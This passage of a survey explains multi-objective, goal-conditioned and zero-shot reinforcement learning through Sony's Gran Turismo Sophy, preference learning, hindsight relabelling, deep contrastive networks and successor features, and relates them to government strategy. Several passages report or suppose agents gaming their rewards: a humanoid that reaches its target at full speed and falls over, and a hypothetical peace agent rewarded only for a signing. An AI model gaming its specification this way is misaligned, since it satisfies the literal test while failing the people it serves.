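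The two measures always agree when the utility is a weighted sum, but with most other utilities the designer has to choose between them. An agent trained on the wrong one could risk something that the people it serves could never get back.

### Speed and etiquette in Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing program from Sony AI, had to combine a clear aim, finishing ahead of other cars, with a loosely defined one, following racing etiquette. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it on a PlayStation racing simulator. In racing, human stewards review each incident in context and decide which drivers, if any, deserve a penalty. The game's data showed when two cars had touched, but not who was to blame. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset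 to learn from.

Wurman and colleagues combined the objectives into one reward, a weighted sum that they tuned by hand. It mainly rewarded distance covered along the track, with penalties for leaving the course and hitting walls. This reward taught the program to follow a fast opponent without risking a pass, so they added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and a matching penalty for falling back.

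Penalising collisions was harder. The team first tried to penalise contact according to fault, but as they modelled blame more closely, the stewards and test drivers increasingly found the driving much too aggressive. This was probably because a program that isn't penalised when the other driver is at fault has little incentive to keep clear. For the final races they penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added a penalty for hitting a car from behind that grew with the difference in speed. On the Sarthe circuit, where the cars were fastest, raising the general penalty made the program timid, so they added a narrower penalty there for unsporting contact, such as sideswiping another car on a straight. Peter Wurman, who led the project, said on the Gran Turismo website that everyone had underestimated how hard it would be to get sportsmanship right without making the program too aggressive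 or too timid.

The choice of training opponents also affected how the program raced. It was too aggressive after training only against the game's built-in drivers, and it became less competitive after training against aggressive opponents.

Even the finished reward did not determine which version of the program should race, because as training continued the program would become slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another. Automated tests eliminated some versions, a committee studied the scores and videos, and test drivers gave their opinions of the finalists. For the Sarthe race, the team chose one policy for the crowded start and a slightly more competitive one for after the first 2,100 metres.

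In July 2021, four copies of the program Sophy raced against four of the world's best players. Sophy had won all three solo time trials, but the human team won the races by 86 points to 70. The researchers then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the last race it still received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human team received one.

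The racing was better than human even though the norm was vague. But people had to find the weights by trial and error. They had a simulator in which they could train a new driver in 7 to 12 days, and experts who could recognise good driving. A cabinet balancing deterrence against diplomacy can't rerun the same crisis with different weights.

Later work on the game still depends on weights. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a weighted combination of reward components that draws on Sophy's. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the components and set the weights. The goal they gave it was to win races "while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model proposed ten rewards,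 and the researchers trained agents on five of them. A model that can interpret video picked the best agent, and one of the researchers commented on that agent's driving.

The researchers ran the whole process ten times. Their limits on collisions and time off the course were the worst values from five Sophy agents. All ten final agents stayed within these limits, and three finished higher than Sophy on average. When a language model replaced the human commentator, only three of the ten stayed within the limits.

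The rewards differed mainly in their weights. Ma and colleagues retuned the weights to match those of a reward whose agent had beaten Sophy, and the rewards then agreed almost perfectly with that one. The researchers left finding better ways to set weights as an open problem. The language models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now well behind the best, so the success rates are little guide to what current models could do.

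### Learning the objectives from teachers

Sophy's designers wrote each component of the reward themselves, but Mu and colleagues learned the components from comparisons. A teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. The program fits a vector reward to the answers and trains a weight-conditioned policy on it.

They tested this on three standard problems and on simulations of an energy store and a three-lane motorway. On the standard problems, the policy's average value across randomly chosen weights was close to that of an agent trained on the true rewards, and on the two simulations it was higher. The teacher's answers came from the true rewards, so they added no information about the goal, which suggests that the learned reward was easier to train on.

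That teacher was a script, which judged 300 pairs under each of 10 sets of weights in every round of questions, for a total of 3,000 judgements per round. A human teacher would face the same heavy workload and would also have to answer hypothetically, judging a ceasefire first as if security had 70 per cent of the weight and then as if it had 20 per cent.

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) let each teacher judge by their own priorities. For each teacher, the program fits a separate reward model, a learned function that predicts that teacher's judgements. It then trains six policies, each weighting the teachers differently. The policies share one store of experience, so each can learn from what the others have tried.

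Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, hopping, running, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. In the running task, one scripted teacher preferred speed and the other preferred a slow gait that saved energy. Pooling all the answers into one reward model failed, and so did averaging the two learned rewards, with returns that stayed low throughout training. LEMUR came closest to the performance of an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards.

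LEMUR's lead over Mu and colleagues' method was less consistent. The comparison used hypervolume, which starts from a poor reference point and measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies matches or beats. LEMUR's hypervolume was about 60 per cent larger on the hopping task, but on the other three tasks the difference was within the normal variation between runs.

The standard budget was 3,900 comparisons per teacher, but 260 were enough for adequate running. Performance remained reasonable when 15 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the method also worked with three and four teachers. In a trial with human feedback, the researchers acted as the teachers, and each gave 200 answers in less than half an hour. One of the resulting policies balanced long strides against calm movement.

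These results need two qualifications. In the main experiments, the program received each scripted teacher's exact weights over the underlying components, although a simpler version without them also learned useful compromises. Also, for each teacher, the scoring counted only the policy, out of six, that served that teacher best. This suits two people who can each have their own robot, but two parties in a coalition must share one policy, and high separate scores don't show that any single policy satisfies both.

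People may also be unable to say which of two outcomes is better. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the teacher answer "incomparable" as well as "better", "worse" or "equal". Researchers often discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that each option is better on some objective. This allows preferences to stay incomplete, whereas a single reward would make every pair of outcomes comparable.

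The answer "incomparable" also makes learning harder, because it shows that objectives conflict but not which option is better on which objective. Drago and colleagues proved that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements gives the fitting problem a simple bowl shape with one lowest point, so the program may settle on a poor solution. Their bound on the error also includes a term that more data does not remove, and they assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are.

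### Policies that stop responding to the weights

A policy can accept any weights as input and still respond properly to only a few of them. Bonin and colleagues found that hindsight relabelling, a popular way to reduce the data needed for training, can cause this. The technique treats whatever the agent achieved in a failed attempt as if that had been the request. In multi-objective learning, this means replacing the requested weights with the balance the agent happened to achieve.

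Suppose a hopping robot is asked to save energy, and it shuffles forward briefly before falling over. Relabelling records the shuffle as a good response to a request for the mix of speed and energy saving it achieved. After many such falls, the agent has trained on only a narrow range of requests.

Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. They first fixed a flaw in the usual formula, which left out any objective that was purely a penalty, such as energy use. Even with this fix, relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task and improved one. In the 19 harmed combinations, relabelling lowered the policy's value by more than 10 per cent for an average of 69 per cent of the possible weights.

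The remedy was to blend three parts of the requested weights with one part of the achieved balance. This cut the average shortfall from 69 per cent of the possible weights to 6 per cent, and brought 16 of the 19 harmed combinations back to normal. The tasks had only two or three objectives, so the evidence doesn't show how well the remedy works with a dozen.

### When priorities shift after training

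Mu and colleagues present quick adaptation as a main advantage of a weight-conditioned policy. The operator of an energy store might care most about cost when electricity is expensive and most about the battery's lifespan when demand puts it under strain. Changing the input weights changes the policy's behaviour at once, without retraining. With a set of policies, the operator switches to another one.

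Adjusting the weights works only for objectives that were in the reward vector during training. If a government trained an agent on security and prosperity and later starts to care about its reputation abroad, no weighting of the original two objectives can represent the new one.

A change of weights in the middle of a task causes another difficulty, because the agent has already acted on the old ones. Suppose a bold plan is worth 10 under the current weights but nothing if they change, while a flexible plan is worth 7 either way. If the chance of a change is one half, the bold plan is worth only 5 on average. An agent trained only with constant weights still chooses the bold plan. To choose the flexible one, it would have to take possible changes into account and train on tasks in which the weights change.

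Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, pose this as an open problem for an AI project manager whose client may re-rank cost, speed and quality halfway through the work. They write that multi-objective methods break when the weights shift during a task. That is too strong for a policy that takes the weights as input, since it can still act sensibly from its current state after a shift, but such a policy does not plan ahead for the shift.

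They also tested managers based on GPT-5 on 20 simulated projects. A manager that assigned every task at the start scored 0.50 for reaching the project's goals and 0.48 for respecting constraints. One that reasoned step by step scored 0.31 for goals and 0.59 for constraints. The scores show a trade-off between these two ways of managing, but they don't show a limit on what training could achieve, because these were 2025 models without special training for the job.

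### Who sets the weights

LEMUR's reward models estimate what each teacher wants, but Adikari and colleagues state that the program never learns from feedback how to weight the teachers. It outputs a set of policies, and each stakeholder selects one after training. In Mu and colleagues' method, the user supplies the weights, also after training.

A designer could automate the choice with a rule, but choosing the rule is also a decision about whose interests count. One of the methods that Adikari and colleagues compared with LEMUR uses a fairness formula that the designer fixes in advance. Averaging the teachers' rewards gives them equal weights, but this isn't neutral either, because the result depends on the units. If security runs from 0 to 100 and prosperity from 0 to 10, security dominates the average.

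Postponing the choice can still make it easier, because ministers who argue about priorities in the abstract may not know what is achievable. Suppose training produces a policy worth (9, 8) alongside (10, 0) and (0, 10). Anyone who gives the first objective a weight between about 0.18 and 0.89 prefers the new policy, so ministers whose weights all fall in that range can adopt it without agreeing on the weights. If the best compromise is (4, 4), more training won't settle the disagreement unless it produces a better policy. Sony had a committee that could choose which version of Sophy would race, but a coalition needs a procedure for choosing that its members will accept even when they lose.

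## Policies that take the goal as an input

AlphaZero trained for a single goal, winning. A goal-conditioned policy instead receives the current goal as an input along with the state, so one network can steer a robot to the kitchen and later to the garage without retraining. Training still requires a way to check whether the policy has reached its goal.

### A reward that depends on the goal

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm that learns to reach changing goals and transfers knowledge between them. It keeps a value function for each goal and updates all of them after every step, as Matthews, Jackson and colleagues explain in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026). An agent on its way to the supermarket could therefore also learn how to reach the other places it passed. In a moderately large simulated world with an element of chance,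 the algorithm outperformed Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

Separate value functions become impractical when there are many goals. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value functions, which use one neural network for all goals. The network takes a state and a goal and estimates the return the agent can expect if it pursues that goal from that state. What it learns about one goal can carry over to similar ones.

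The training objective is an average over goals. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, a paper on robots that follow written instructions, give it in this form, slightly simplified here:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ], with g drawn from p(g)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, which the policy chooses from the state sₜ and the goal g, and p(g) is the probability that training sets the goal g. The reward tests for success:

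r(s, a, g) = 1 if d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The function φ picks out the part of the state that matters for the goal, such as the position of a cup. The function d measures how far that part is from the goal, and ε is the tolerance.

Adding the goal to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. The new state is the pair (s, g), and the transition probabilities become

P((s′, g′) | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise

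Adding the goal to the state leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. A maze with 100 squares, any of which can be the goal, becomes a task with 10,000 states, one for each pair of agent square and goal square. The designer specifies one fixed reward function for all goals, which gives a reward when the two squares match. Standard algorithms then work as usual.

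A policy's average success rate across goals can hide failures. If a tenth of the training goals are distant, a policy that reaches all but the distant ones still succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

### Learning from failed attempts

An agent that earns a reward only at the goal learns almost nothing until it gets there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one of them. The agent receives a random starting row and a random target row, and gets a reward of −1 for every move that doesn't produce the target.

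Suppose the row has four bits, the start is 0000 and the target is 1110. The agent flips the fourth bit, then the second, and the attempt ends at 0101. The program stores both moves with their original target, and every reward is −1. It then stores the same moves again as if the target had been 0101 all along:

| Move | Result | Reward for target 1110 | Reward for target 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 4 | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
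| Flip bit 2 | 0101 | −1 | 0 |

The second copy records a success, so the network can learn from it to flip bit 2 when the row is 0001 and the target is 0101. After many such examples, it can learn to flip the bits that differ from the target, and so reach targets it has never reached before.

Changing the target afterwards is valid because the target affects which bits the agent chooses to flip, but not what happens when it flips them. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

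A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits (8,192 possible rows) without relabelling, but easily solved it at 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ rows) with relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that rewarding the agent for exploring would not have helped, because there are far too many rows to visit. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the target would have worked for this puzzle, but closeness is harder to measure well in other tasks. When they trained a simulated robot arm to move objects, relabelling worked better with the plain success test than with rewards for getting closer. The trained policies also worked on a physical robot.

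Later tests found weaknesses. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirmed the result at 50 bits, but found that performance fell drastically in a navigation task as the number of dimensions grew. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios, 2025) added relabelling to an AlphaZero-style program. The program struggled to learn with too few relabelled examples, and it forgot earlier experience and became less stable with too many.

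Relabelling can also reinforce bad habits. Some later methods imitate the relabelled attempts without using a reward. If a robot sets out for B and ends up at C, such a method treats the attempt as a good way to reach C and does not use the failure to reach B. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction that makes the robot less likely to repeat those actions when the goal is B. To estimate how badly the robot missed, the program learns from the robot's own attempts which places are a few steps apart. The corrected method matched or beat leading alternatives on the paper's tasks. The 2017 technique is less prone to this problem because it also stores every attempt with its original goal.

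### Value as the likelihood of reaching a goal

Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates the likelihood of reaching a goal without using a reward. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that a network trained to recognise which states follow which actions learns a goal-conditioned value function.

The program records the agent's behaviour and picks a moment at which the agent took action a in state s. It then picks a later state from the same recording, after a random delay that is usually short. With γ = 0.99, the average delay is about 100 steps. The network has to match this later state with the moment it came from, among many moments from other recordings. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, give the score that a perfect network would assign. Apart from a term that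 depends only on the goal, it is

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

The numerator is the probability that the agent will be at g after the random delay, and the denominator is how often g occurs overall. If lifting a certain cube leads to a finished tower 4 per cent of the time, and finished towers occur 1 per cent of the time overall, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The denominator is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. Training adjusts the policy towards such actions.

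The recordings supply all the labels, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour. But the designer still decides which features of a state count as the goal. Matthews and colleagues point out that the method assumes each state achieves exactly one goal. This assumption suits "be at this position" but not "wash the dishes", which many different states satisfy.

### Networks with up to a thousand layers

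Most reinforcement learning networks have only two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones with the contrastive method. They counted how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the simulated robot spent near its goal. Five of their ten tasks show the range:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |
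| Four-legged "ant" in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant in a long winding maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid walking to a target | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows a thousandfold improvement, but the humanoid still spent only 6 per cent of its time near the goal. The deep contrastive networks beat all the other methods tested on eight of the ten tasks. Standard reward-based algorithms did not improve with more than four layers.

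Performance often jumped at a particular depth, and behaviour changed too. A humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. At 256 layers, a humanoid in a U-shaped maze learned to vault over the wall instead of going round it. The largest version had 1,024 layers in the networks that score actions and 512 in the policy, and performance was still improving. Training it took 134 hours, compared with about three hours for 4 layers. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*.

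The effect of depth is clear in one maze, where the ant must first walk away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even if they were behind the wall, whereas the 64-layer network's values followed the actual route.

Deep networks also gathered better data. Wang and colleagues had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow.

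When Wang and colleagues trained on fixed datasets, deeper networks performed much worse in two of three environments and slightly better in the third. This result matters for strategy because a student of war learns mostly from a fixed historical record.

### Distant goals, and staying there

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, predict when the agent will arrive. For each future step, their network estimates the chance of reaching the goal at that step if the agent has not reached it earlier. From these chances the program calculates P(T > t), the probability that the arrival time T is later than step t. The value of an action is

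Q = −Σ γᵗ P(T > t)

so faster arrival means a higher value. Medical researchers use the same mathematics, called survival analysis, to study how long patients live. It can use attempts that end before the agent arrives, just as a medical study can use patients who are still alive when it ends.

With 32 layers, this method clearly beat the 64-layer contrastive networks on 7 of 12 tasks, including all the ant mazes. When both methods were retrained on a version of the largest maze made four times bigger, the new method reached the goal in more than 80 per cent of attempts and the contrastive method in fewer than 30 per cent.

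The first version of the method rewarded only reaching the target. A humanoid trained this way reached it in every attempt, but ran at full speed and fell over on arrival, so it spent almost no time there. The researchers changed the test to require 32 consecutive steps at the target. The humanoid then learned to slow down and stayed there for nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps.

In October 2026, Park and colleagues published a program that learned to stack up to eight simulated cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Two well-known exploration methods had not succeeded once at stacking eight cubes in a billion steps. The program applied forces directly to the cubes in the eight-cube task, but it also stacked five cubes with a robot gripper, which none of the five rival methods did.

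The program breaks a distant goal into waypoints. Its network represents each state as a point on a sphere, with the points arranged to reflect how states follow one another in time. A formula places the waypoints between the current state and the goal. The program estimates how many waypoints the task needs, using fewer as the tower nears completion, and sends the policy towards the furthest one the policy seems able to reach. Versions with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on the eight-cube tower. Park and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where the program received the exact positions of the cubes, and they did not compare it with the survival method.

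Smaller networks remain much less reliable. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on nine tasks. The best method for each task succeeded in 8 to 74 per cent of attempts. Part of the difficulty is that raw coordinates point the policy straight through a wall when the goal lies behind it. Giving the policy a direction in the network's learned representation helped on most tasks, but early in training that direction is unreliable for distant goals. Waypoints chosen from places the agent had already visited made learning more reliable but reduced performance when the ant had to move a ball to a target.

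### Combining experiences and meeting new goals

An agent that has travelled from A to B and from B to C may still fail to get from A to C, which requires combining the two experiences. This is called stitching. Wang and colleagues tested it by training a simulated ant only on goals up to 3 units away, then giving it goals up to about 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest.

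Results with fixed datasets are mixed. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports large gains in stitching when the agent is a point moving through a maze, but no consistent gain when it controls an ant or humanoid body. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that describes a goal by its distance from other states. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a goal ten steps away has a value of 0.9¹⁰, and taking the logarithm to base 0.9 recovers the distance. DAGR's addition improved results on all but one of the navigation tasks in which the agent received exact positions. On manipulation tasks and puzzles, it matched or fell below the original method.

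A policy handles new goals most easily when they resemble its training goals, as with unseen targets in the bit-flipping puzzle. Xiao and colleagues tested a larger jump with a robot model that follows written instructions. With enough training data, it completed about 99 per cent of a standard set of simulated tasks. When they trained it on only a tenth of 90 tasks, it completed 24.4 per cent of those it had not seen. The model had already learned from many other robot recordings, which may have helped.

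### What a government could ask for

A goal-conditioned policy can receive a new goal at any step. The waypoint methods rely on this to give the policy a new target every few steps. If a government changed its aim from holding a town to evacuating it, such a policy could switch immediately, provided its training had prepared it for both.

Each goal still needs a test for success. Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal as a yes-or-no function of the state, and their relabelling also needs a way to take any state and find a goal that the state satisfies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning the policy on a goal does not solve the problem of specifying a reward. Their method can use an abstract goal only if someone first translates it into observable states, waypoints or properties that a rule can check.

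A goal can be a condition that many states satisfy rather than one exact state. Matthews and colleagues worked with Craftax, a computer game that generates a new world for every episode and shows the player only part of it. The same view never recurs, so asking the agent to reach a particular view would be pointless. They instead used 512 checkable conditions as goals, such as owning a stone pickaxe or standing next to a furnace. Their network estimates values for all 512 at once, and training ran only about a third slower than training on one goal at a time. This network has no output for conditions outside the list, but they also combined it with a second network that takes the goal as an input.

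A government could write a similar list. An observer can check conditions such as "the border crossing is open" and, if the state includes a count of days, "nobody has fired across the line for 90 days". "A favourable settlement" can't be checked in the same way, because it depends on what was given up and what else was available, and ministers can read the same treaty and disagree. A treaty could also meet every condition on the list and still be bad for a reason nobody thought to include. The humanoid that fell over at its target had passed its original test perfectly, and an agent rewarded when the parties sign similarly has no incentive to make the peace last.

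A yes-or-no test also leaves out trade-offs. An agent trained only to bring about a ceasefire would prefer a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success and terrible losses to one with an 85 per cent chance and few losses. Adding a limit on casualties to the test would help, but the agent would still ignore losses just below the limit. Some methods avoid this by taking any reward function as input instead of a goal.

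A further problem with hindsight relabelling in politics is that it assumes the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions, whereas an adversary responds to what it believes the agent wants. Suppose a government that wants a strip of borderland offers talks, and its neighbour accepts. If a program relabels this as an attempt to get the neighbour's leaders into talks before overthrowing them, it records a success. But the neighbour would probably have refused if it had known of that aim. Including the neighbour's beliefs in the state would fix this error, but a government can rarely observe them.

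## Learning before the reward is known

A goal-conditioned policy needs a family of goals to train on, so someone must know roughly what users will later want. Zero-shot reinforcement learning removes this requirement. The agent first learns about its world without any reward, and once it is given a reward, it produces a suitable policy with little or no further learning. If this worked for strategy, an agent could do much of its learning before ministers had agreed on their aims.

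### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. In the first, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records only which states followed which actions. In the second, it receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen to exploit gaps in the records, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the records alone.

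Their algorithm explores using artificial rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, it creates a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and uses a standard learning method to find policies that get there. The agent then follows a random mix of these policies and counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. These counts give estimated transition probabilities, which reduce finding a policy for any given reward function to an ordinary planning problem.

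Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall in return. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a lower-order term, the number of episodes the algorithm needs is

H⁵S²A / ε²

and Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm with the same guarantee can need fewer than about H²S²A/ε². An agent that knows its reward from the start needs about H²SA/ε², so ignorance of the reward multiplies the necessary experience by a factor of S. With a known reward, the agent only has to estimate how good the next state will be on average, which is one number per action. To be ready for any reward, it has to estimate the probability of every possible next state.

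The agent needs less extra exploration if the later reward will be one of N fixed possibilities. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for this case in which the exploration needed grows with S and the logarithm of N. Going from 10 to 1,000 possible rewards would therefore only triple it. A cabinet would need far less exploration if it could list its possible aims.

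These guarantees assume a finite list of states that the agent can tell apart, transition probabilities that stay the same from one episode to the next, and as many restarts as the bound requires. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a region give about a billion states, which makes S² about 10¹⁸. Later work replaces S with d, the number of features that describe the world. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound of this kind that grows with d³. In worlds that are linear in such features, the penalty for not knowing the reward disappears (*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, 2022). Researchers have also extended the approach to games with opponents, including the zero-sum games in *On Reward-Free RL with Kernel and Neural Function Approximations* (2021), but the rules of the game must still stay fixed.

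Jin and colleagues also assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Their algorithm can then safely ignore states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because those states hardly affect the return. But in foreign policy, a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh everything else. A designer could score nuclear war at 0 and all other outcomes close to 1, but ε would then have to be very small for the agent to tell a good settlement from a bad one, and making ε a thousand times smaller takes a million times as many episodes.

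### Successor features

Planning from scratch for each new reward can be slow in a large world. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do most of the calculation in advance. They describe each state s by a list of numerical features φ(s) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = w · φ(s). The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of the features it can expect to meet:

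ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states that follow when the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to the policy. The weights are the same at every step, so they can come outside the sum, and the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

Suppose a government describes a region by two features, whether the border is quiet and whether trade is flowing, and looks three steps ahead with γ = 0.5:

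| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison the border | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.75, 0.25) |
| Negotiate a treaty | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) |

If the government cares equally about both, with weights (1, 1), the garrison is worth 2 and the treaty 1. If it decides that trade matters four times as much, the garrison is worth 2.75 and the treaty 3.25. It can compute the new values without trying either policy again. The arithmetic is the same as in multi-objective learning, except that the features need not be things anyone values, only quantities that can later be combined into a reward.

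A new reward may call for a policy other than the two existing ones, so comparing those two is not enough. The fuller version of the method trains one network using randomly drawn weight vectors z. The network takes z as an input and learns to act well for the reward z · φ(s). When the real reward becomes available, linear regression on some states and their rewards finds the z that fits best. In the example, rewards of 1, 4 and 5 for states with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give z = (1, 4), which the network then uses to choose actions. If the fit is exact and training was perfect, the resulting policy is optimal.

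How well the agent does depends heavily on the features, because it represents rewards as weighted sums of them. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, consider places arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock. One feature per hour would work, but the sine and cosine of the hour's angle are enough, because a weighted sum of them can peak at any hour. An agent in a maze does badly with its x and y coordinates as features, even though they describe its position perfectly. A weighted sum of x and y can only reward going as far as possible in one direction, not stopping at a particular place along the way.

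The two clock features also cannot represent some rewards. For example, if the reward is 1 for every even hour and −1 for every odd hour, the regression gives both features a weight of zero, so the agent treats all hours as equally good.

### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier found a way to learn the features along with the policies, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). They start from the successor measure M, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after an action. Multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and adding up gives the action's value. A full table of M would need an entry for every combination of state, action and later state, and a separate table for each policy, so the method compresses it:

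M(s, a, s′) ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] ρ(s′)

The forward vector F summarises where policy z goes from here, the backward vector B summarises how agents come to reach s′, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. Substituting this into the value gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data

The program sets the agent a task by averaging the backward vectors B of some states, each multiplied by the state's reward. The policy takes this average, z_r, and picks the action with the highest F · z_r. Because training keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and on the same scale, z_r is the same as the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the reward on B.

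If the compression were exact, the policy would be optimal for every reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exact compression requires vectors at least as long as the number of state-action pairs, or infinitely long vectors if the world is continuous. With shorter vectors, the value estimates for some rewards can be wrong by any amount, much as the clock features miss the alternating reward. Forward-backward learning therefore relies on people eventually choosing rewards that it represents well.

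### How close zero-shot policies come

Touati and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks in which simulated bodies walk, run, jump or flip, or a point moves through a maze. They trained it on existing recordings without rewards, then specified each task with 10,000 states labelled with rewards or, in the maze, with the goal itself. For comparison, they trained a standard algorithm separately on each task, using the same recordings with rewards included. Forward-backward policies reached 81 per cent of that algorithm's score on average, and 85 per cent when the recordings came from an agent that had sought out novelty. The best of ten kinds of successor features reached 74 per cent. All the environments were small and deterministic.

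Training has since proved unreliable. The correct forward vectors depend on where the policy takes the agent, but the policy is itself determined by the forward vectors. Zheng and colleagues trained the method for 100,000 steps in a world with three states and three actions, and it still did not settle on the right answer. Their simpler version learns only where the policy that collected the data tends to go, then improves on that policy once for each reward. It scored 24 per cent higher on average across ten sets of tasks, although one round of improvement may not be enough when a task needs several.

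The results varied widely. On a four-legged robot, the simpler version scored 645 and the original 246. When a robot arm had to move a cube, both succeeded in at most 3 per cent of attempts, while a method built around distances to goals succeeded in 30 per cent. Methods that prepare for any reward can therefore perform much worse on a particular kind of task than a method designed for it.

Some of the shortfall comes from the regression and can be corrected afterwards. Least squares fits the reward across all the labelled states, so it may misestimate the rewards of a few excellent states among thousands of mediocre ones. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts z so that the estimated rewards of good states are clearly higher than the rest, while staying near the least-squares fit. This improved performance on 42 of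 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. In one maze, it raised the success rate of forward-backward policies from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent, but in another the rate fell from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent. The networks were unchanged, so in most of these tasks the model already contained a better policy than the one the regression had selected.

Gaps in the data are harder to repair. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed every leftward move from a set of maze recordings and sought policies for reaching two different goals. The forward-backward method overvalued the missing moves and reached neither goal. A version that lowers its value estimates for actions not in the data reached both. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, address the same weakness after training. They evaluate each candidate policy only on states in the data and steer the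 choice of z towards policies the data support. Both methods make the agent more cautious where data are missing, but neither can supply the missing outcomes.

### When the agent must find the reward by acting

Regression needs states with known rewards. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), the framework's main assumption is that the reward is fully known when the agent starts its task. But often the reward function is unknown and the agent sees a reward only after it acts, as when the reward depends on a user's reaction or tomorrow's electricity price.

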